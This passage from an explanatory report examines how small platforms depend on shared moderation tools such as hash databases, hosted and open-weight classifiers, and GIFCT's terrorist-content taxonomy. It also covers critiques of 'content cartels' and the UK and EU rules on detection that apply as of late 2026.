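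A better classifier reduces the work of reviewing flagged images. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool sent a team 1,000 images, the new one would send about 520. This might determine whether a platform with two reviewers can use such a tool.

A platform approved to use OpenAI's classifier would have trouble replacing it. Rodriguez and colleagues write that platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of classifiers to detect new abuse images. OpenAI's guidance lists products from Thorn and Google as alternatives, but only OpenAI's classifier has a model card. A platform that lost access to it could not use published figures to judge how much better or worse a replacement would be.

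### Whether open weights end dependence

No one can cut off a platform that runs its own copy of gpt-oss-safeguard, as happened to the five nonmembers that lost GIFCT's database in 2022. Supporters of open models argue that platforms with their own copy therefore don't depend on the developer, but the definition of dependence also includes being unable to check or replace a tool.

| | Shared hash list | Hosted classifier | Open-weight model |
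|---|---|---|---|
| Checking its judgments | Takes people who can assess matches | Takes people who can assess flags | Takes the same people, but the platform can run unlimited tests |
| Replacing it | Hard, since few organizations hold lists | Varies, and is hardest for child abuse images | Easier, since several models read written policies |
| If the provider stops | New entries stop arriving | Detection stops | The copy keeps working but gets no fixes |

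IFTAS's shutdown shows that open code can preserve some shared tools but not others. IFTAS also closed FediCheck, a tool that helped administrators decide which other servers to block, but published the code so that anyone could run it (IFTAS, 2025). Publishing the detection service's code could not have saved that service, because administrators would still have needed access to hash lists, legal advice and someone to review matches. IFTAS had paid for these on behalf of all eight services.

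An open-weight classifier avoids one of those problems because it doesn't need a hash list. It also goes out of date more slowly than a list used to catch the latest copies of an attack video. But people invent new slang and new ways around detection, and a small team has to notice when its model starts missing them. When a new version comes out, someone has to install it and test the policy again. With a hosted service, the provider installs new versions, but it may do so at a time the platform didn't choose.

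Many small platforms may do best to have someone else run an open model for them. A web host could run one for hundreds of forums, split the computing cost among them and employ an engineer who understands the model. Each forum could keep its own policy. The forums would depend on the host, but less than they would on the owner of a closed model, because they could switch to another host that offered the same weights. They would not have that choice for detecting child abuse images, because the best detectors are likely to stay restricted.

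A platform can prepare to switch tools while its current one still works. It should keep its written policy and a few hundred labeled posts, with private details removed, outside the provider's system. If the provider closes or the model gets worse, the platform can run a replacement on the same posts and see which decisions change. Without those posts, it could still install another model in an afternoon, but it wouldn't know how well the new model enforced its rules.

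## When a shared tool becomes the expected standard

A small platform usually adopts a shared tool because it has no realistic alternative. Once many platforms use it, people start to expect it, and a platform without the tool has to explain why. The pressure on that platform depends on whether the tool is a default, a minimum, an industry norm or a legal duty.

| Status | Meaning | What a platform risks by departing from it | Example |
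|---|---|---|---|
| Default | A setting or rule that applies until someone changes it | Nothing | PolicyLM-1B's flagging threshold of 0.115 |
| Minimum | The least a platform must do to join or use something | Refusal | GIFCT's membership criteria |
| Industry norm | What similar platforms do and outsiders expect | Criticism or lost partners | Searching for known child abuse images in the United States |
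| Legal duty | What the law requires | Fines or orders | Reporting those images to NCMEC |

American law doesn't make companies search for child abuse images, so hash matching is only a norm there, although a strong one.

A shared tool can become the expected standard without anyone planning the whole process. The largest platforms adopted PhotoDNA in the years after its invention in 2009. In December 2024, Ofcom finalized its first code of practice on illegal content for platforms where users share material. Smith (2025), in *Ofcom's proactive technology measures*, notes that the code recommended two automatic methods for detecting child abuse material, hash matching and web address matching. Ofcom had also suggested keyword matching to detect fraud but dropped it from that code.

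The standard emerged from a series of decisions, and nobody in 2009 was deciding what British websites should do 15 years later. Regulators want evidence that a measure works and that companies can afford it, and a widely used tool has plenty of both kinds. Wide use can therefore help get a tool written into the rules, even if platforms first chose it because it was the only one available.

### How GIFCT's categories grew

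GIFCT's founders, four competing companies, needed a definition of terrorist content they could all accept, and no international definition existed. They settled on the UN Security Council's sanctions list (GIFCT, 2021). A company could add the hash of an image or video to the shared database only if the company had removed the item as terrorist content and a listed group had produced it. Nearly all the hashes were of material from groups such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and the Islamic State.

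The Christchurch attacker belonged to no listed group, so the 2019 video fell outside these rules. GIFCT created a separate label for it and then a protocol for similar attacks. But the database still took only images and videos, so in July 2021 members could share hashes of the Christchurch video but not of the attacker's manifesto. The gunman who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, had cited that manifesto as an inspiration. After commissioning proposals from outside experts, GIFCT extended the taxonomy to manifestos and to publications that carry a terrorist group's branding.

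That extension changed the rules much more than the contents, since texts still made up only about 0.05% of the distinct items at the end of 2025.

A less visible change in what qualifies for GIFCT's database may matter more. In 2021, "glorification of terrorist acts" was a label for content from groups on the UN list. Now a behavior label can qualify content by itself, and GIFCT no longer follows any single government's list. This lets members add propaganda from far-right groups that the UN never listed, but it also means a vague category is no longer limited to listed groups. GIFCT says the taxonomy is meant for severe content produced by terrorists and violent extremists, but someone still has to decide who fits that description.

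| Label | July 2019 | July 2021 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 85.5% | 77.2% | 75.94% | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence | 4.8% | 14.3% | 16.65% | 16.02% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 9.1% | 1.7% | 5.27% | 6.29% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.14% | 2.07% |
| Footage from particular attacks | 0.6% | 6.7% | Counted separately | Counted separately |

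The 2019 and 2021 figures include footage from particular attacks, while the later ones cover only labels for behavior. Without that footage, glorification would have made up about 86% of the labels in 2019 and 83% in 2021. Its share has fallen steadily, but glorification, the category critics found hardest to define, still accounts for three quarters of the labels.

### Why glorification is more contested than child abuse

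An image of child sexual abuse is harmful regardless of who posts it or what they write underneath, but whether a post glorifies an attack depends on the attitude it expresses. If militants film themselves celebrating a bombing, a supporter may post the video to win recruits, and a human rights group may post the same file, with the same hash, as evidence.

Companies knew about this difficulty. Douek quotes Brian Fishman, then Facebook's head of counterterrorism, who pointed out that academics, journalists and activists who oppose extremism have legitimate reasons to share terrorist content. David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, objected that GIFCT was asking companies to make fine legal judgments about what counts as incitement or glorification.

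Governments can also get such judgments badly wrong. In April 2019, a French government unit asked the Internet Archive to remove more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda. The addresses included a page of out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings.

Unlike a hash list, a classifier can take the accompanying text into account. If the human rights group's caption describes the video as evidence of a war crime, a model that takes a written policy as input could apply an exception for documentation. But whoever writes the policy must still decide how much sympathy for a cause amounts to condoning an attack.

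#### The focus on Islamist groups

BSR's human rights assessment found that many of the people it consulted thought the database reflected a wider bias in counterterrorism, with too much attention to Islamist extremism and too little to white supremacists. Even if the founders chose the sanctions list only because it was the easiest one to agree on, they would still have built a database full of Islamist material.

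Other government lists can have the same effect. Douek writes that Facebook and Twitter removed Islamic State supporters more often than white supremacists in the United States because the government kept no equivalent list of white supremacist groups.

A platform that relies on a government's list of terrorist organizations also accepts whatever changes that government makes to it. In February 2025, the United States designated several drug cartels as terrorist organizations, and Canada followed under American pressure. In *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, Stabile (2025) asks how GIFCT would respond if governments pressed it to cover cartels too. GIFCT's current taxonomy leaves it freer to refuse than a rule tied to American designations would.

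### Censorship creep and content cartels

The legal scholar Danielle Citron coined the term "censorship creep" for this kind of expansion. In Douek's summary, people build a tool to remove one kind of content, such as child abuse images, and then use it for others, such as terrorist propaganda. Douek argues that cooperation between companies also expands. They agreed to enforce more uniform rules when they could have competed to build the best detection systems. Douek calls the result "content cartels", arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate oversight.

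Sharing hashes of child abuse images works well because the images are illegal, fairly easy to define and harmful in every context.

Douek's next premise is that people cite this success as a reason to share judgments about content that is harder to define. The evidence for this is good, because the people involved often made the comparison themselves. The companies behind the terrorism database cited PhotoDNA. A US Senate committee pointed to NCMEC when it called for cooperation against foreign influence campaigns, and others wanted a database like GIFCT's for deepfakes.

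Douek then argues that companies gain the most from acting together on controversial decisions, because a united front spreads the blame. After Apple removed the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones's content from iTunes, other platforms quickly did the same. Mark Zuckerberg decided at 3 a.m. to remove Jones from Facebook, after hearing about Apple's move. These companies reached the same result without a shared database, so giving every platform its own tools wouldn't prevent this kind of uniformity.

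The last premise is that early plans include independent oversight, which then disappears. This was a fair description of GIFCT in February 2020, when Douek's essay appeared. It is less accurate now that GIFCT is a separate nonprofit and publishes far more, but outsiders still haven't audited a random sample of the entries.

Douek concludes that a group of companies with unaccountable power over speech can be as harmful as a monopoly. Part of the harm is a false appearance of agreement. If ten platforms remove a video because one company labeled it, the public may assume that all ten reviewed it and agreed. Technical terms make this worse, since "hashing" sounds like a measurement even when the decision behind it was political. A classifier's score of 0.93 could easily give the same impression.

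Douek accepts that GIFCT's members remain free to ignore a match but doubts that this helps small companies much, because they lack the time to check each item. JustPaste.it found joining GIFCT time-consuming even though it relied on classifications already in the database. Such a platform uses other companies' labels by default, even though it isn't required to.

#### What Douek would keep

Douek doesn't want platforms to stop cooperating. Cooperation helps small platforms, and some threats are visible only to companies that share information. One suspected Russian intelligence operation in 2019 used more than 30 platforms and nine languages. A platform's own efforts can also fail because of what others allow. When Pinterest acted against vaccine misinformation, its users could still link to the same material elsewhere.

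Douek therefore sorts content by how suitable it is for cooperation. Platforms should share tools when content is illegal, fairly easy to define and hard to detect without technology that few can build. They should make and defend their own rules when content is legal and people reasonably disagree about it, and Douek puts glorification of terrorism in this group. For everything in between, the decision should depend on evidence about how common and harmful the content is and how accurate the tools are.

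Douek also proposes several safeguards:

- Independent experts should be able to demand information and audit the results.
- Smaller platforms and other affected groups should have a real say in what the tools look for.
- Published statistics should reward accuracy, since a count of hashes added rewards only adding more.
- A successful appeal on one platform should correct the shared entry for all of them.

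The appeals proposal would help most with errors like the inclusion of the Colombian cartoon in Meta's image bank, but an open-weight classifier has no shared entry to correct.

In a review of the essay for Jotwell, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann adds the worry that platforms that judge posts together may decide they also need to know what their users do elsewhere online. Lantern's participants already share account details, though only to find people who exploit children.

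### The risks of not sharing

The best reply to Douek comes from people who share many of the same concerns. One of them, a participant in the Global Network Initiative's 2025 discussion, thought that not sharing hashes probably carried the larger human rights risk. The rights at stake include privacy as well as freedom of expression, because each new copy of a video of a child's abuse violates that child's privacy again.

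This was one person's judgment, and nobody measured the two risks. It is convincing for child abuse images, where wrongful matches are fairly rare and missing an image does severe harm. It is much weaker for a video that may condone an attack. Other participants warned about scope creep as companies move from hashes to web addresses and usernames, and as banks explore contributing signals about fraud and child exploitation. They wanted any restriction on speech to be necessary and proportionate, with a clear legal basis and a legitimate purpose.

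Douek and the participant would probably agree about child abuse images. The harder disagreement is over legal but disturbing content. The answer there depends on how much damage the content does if it stays up and how often platforms remove something valuable by mistake, and neither of them had good figures for this.

#### Mitts on differing and converging rules

The political scientist Tamar Mitts studied what happens when platforms have different rules. Her book *Safe Havens for Hate* follows more than 100 hate groups and militant organizations, from the Proud Boys to the Islamic State. According to Stabile's review, Mitts found that they move between platforms in search of large audiences they can reach without being suspended.

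Users who moved to the less regulated platform Gab after Twitter suspended them became significantly more likely to post hateful content and to engage with material from the Oath Keepers, a militia group. These users chose Gab, so they may have been more committed than others whom Twitter suspended, but the finding still suggests that a ban on one platform can worsen users' behavior on another.

This is evidence for common rules, though Mitts also sees a drawback in what she calls platform convergence. As platforms adopt similar policies, extremists have fewer places to go, but a few companies gain too much power over what everyone else can say online.

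A platform can deny extremists a refuge without joining a consortium. In late 2022, TamTam, which is not a GIFCT member, removed more than a dozen channels linked to the white supremacist Terrorgram Collective after users began arriving from Telegram. Stabile suggests studying whether close monitoring and public pressure can produce such results elsewhere.

Norms can also weaken. Stabile points out that several of GIFCT's founding companies have cut their safety staff. If large companies add fewer hashes as a result, the database becomes less useful to every small member, even though none of those members chose a lower standard.

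### What the law requires in late 2026

Britain has gone further than the European Union in turning detection tools into official expectations.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UK: matching known child abuse images | In Ofcom's codes since March 2025 |
| UK: matching intimate images shared without consent | In the codes since autumn 2026 |
| UK: matching terrorist content, and detecting new child abuse images | Before Parliament |
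| EU: terrorist content | Platforms must obey removal orders but need not use automated tools |
| EU: child abuse images | Proposed regulation under negotiation |

Ofcom's codes fall between an industry norm and a legal duty. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content, and the codes recommend ways to do it. The UK government says a platform may use other measures if it can show they are equally effective. But a platform that follows every relevant measure in a code counts as having complied.

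Recommending a tool makes it the safe choice. If a photo-sharing site wants to use its own classifier instead of a recommended hash list, it has to gather evidence that the classifier protects users equally well, while a competitor that adopts the list doesn't have to. The site's lawyer may well advise it to use the list, even if the classifier is better.

On November 16, 2026, Ofcom announced that it was extending the codes. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends that certain platforms use hash matching for terrorist content and that more of them, including pornography services, use it for child abuse images. It also recommends technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images. According to Murray's *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), Ofcom may issue the amended codes if neither House of Parliament objects within 40 days, and the codes take effect 21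 days after they are issued. The earliest they could take effect is therefore mid-January 2027.

Ofcom's public language was stronger than this. It announced the changes under the headline *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, although the measures were recommendations that Parliament could still reject. Two months earlier, Ofcom (2026) had warned technology companies that they had only weeks to adopt its measures on intimate images. A small company without a lawyer could easily conclude that it had no alternative to the recommended measures.

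A regulator can also strengthen one database's market position by naming it. For intimate images, Ofcom recommends "a hash database such as the market leader, StopNCII." This wording lets platforms use a rival, but cautious platforms will probably choose StopNCII because the regulator named it, which would extend its lead.

Organizations that run databases can influence the rules too. According to the summary of the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, the IWF's evidence shaped the November measures. Ofcom had good reason to listen, because the IWF knows more about this material than almost anyone. But the IWF also runs a list that more platforms may now subscribe to, which is a reason for Ofcom to hear from others as well.

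For terrorism and child abuse, Ofcom can go further and issue a notice requiring a platform to use detection technology. In May 2026, it published guidance on these notices and advised the government on minimum standards of accuracy. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom favored accrediting tools through audits and rejected mandatory independent testing. Outsiders would learn more about a tool's errors from independent tests than from audits, particularly if the auditors rely on the developer's own figures.

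#### The European Union

The EU's terrorist content regulation, which has applied since 2022, requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of an order from a national authority. Platforms where such content keeps appearing must also take measures against it, but they choose which ones, and authorities can't require them to use automated tools. Early drafts of the law had cited GIFCT's database, which shows that a shared tool can come close to becoming a legal requirement.

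Smith contrasts the British approach with the EU's Digital Services Act, which prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. The EU has debated a separate regulation on child sexual abuse for years. Lawmakers still hadn't passed it when negotiations resumed in Brussels and the IWF launched a petition urging them to. Until they agree, European platforms have no general duty to check uploads against a list of abuse images.

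### Whether editable policies prevent uniformity

Published classifier policies are also starting to become an expected standard, though they are far less established than shared hash databases. In March 2026, OpenAI released its teen safety policies through ROOST's Model Community. They cover six areas: gore, explicit sexual material, unhealthy body ideals, risky stunts and challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted products or services.

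OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and strongly encourages developers to adapt and extend them. In the same announcement, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which advised on the policies, says they help "set a meaningful safety floor across the ecosystem." If the policies are a floor, a developer who weakens them has done something wrong, rather than just changed a default.

The difference matters because some of these categories are closer to glorification than to child abuse. Suppose a support forum for teenagers recovering from eating disorders adopts the policy on body ideals. Members may need to describe what they used to do to lose weight, and a rule written for general use could flag those posts. The forum can add an exception, but if people treat the policy as a minimum standard, the forum's owner may worry that the exception looks like weaker protection for children.

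The hazard categories from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, are harder to edit. MLCommons wrote them to test whether chatbots give harmful answers, and they include violent crimes, hate, defamation and unqualified specialist advice. Meta based Llama Guard's categories on them and added one for the misuse of tools that run code. A forum that downloads Llama Guard gets categories that MLCommons designed for a different purpose, and it can't add a reliable new one without retraining the model. Other developers have a reason to use the same categories because doing so makes their scores easier to compare.

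#### Whether adopters edit them

A policy that anyone can edit prevents uniformity only if people edit it. There doesn't seem to be any public count of how many developers have changed OpenAI's teen policies and how many use them word for word. One organization, everyone.ai, which also advised OpenAI, has added its own policy on risks such as young people relying too much on a chatbot. But everyone.ai has a chief scientist, so its example is weak evidence of what a volunteer will do.

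GIFCT's members have commented on only about 2% of the shared hashes, which suggests that many companies won't use their freedom to disagree with a shared tool. The comparison with open classifiers is imperfect because feedback on a hash mostly helps other companies, while a platform that edits its own classifier policy gets the benefit itself. If the policy keeps removing harmless posts, users will be annoyed and the platform will have a reason to fix it. Mistakes that affect only a few users may not create enough pressure for a fix.

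ROOST could test whether the fear of uniformity is justified by asking platforms which published policies they use and what they changed. The fear would look exaggerated if most had rewritten the exceptions or removed whole categories. If most had changed only the platform's name, those policies would already be a common standard.

#### What regulators expect so far

No regulator appears to have named an open-weight safety model or a published policy pack as expected practice. Ofcom's November recommendation comes closest. Because matching finds only known images, a platform that follows the recommendation will in practice need a classifier. It can't use gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies only text, so it will have to use one of the few specialized image classifiers, such as OpenAI's restricted one. Regulators are therefore starting to expect classifiers for the kind of content where platforms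 have the fewest to choose from.

Open models could also become an expected standard. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on detection technology for a broader range of harms, and its 2025 proposals included fraud and illegal suicide content. Much of that content is text, which a small platform could check fairly cheaply with a model that reads a written policy. If Ofcom named a particular model or policy as an example, as it did with StopNCII, platforms would have a legal reason to leave the policy unedited. Ofcom could avoid this by asking each platform to show how well its model and policy work on a sample of its own content.
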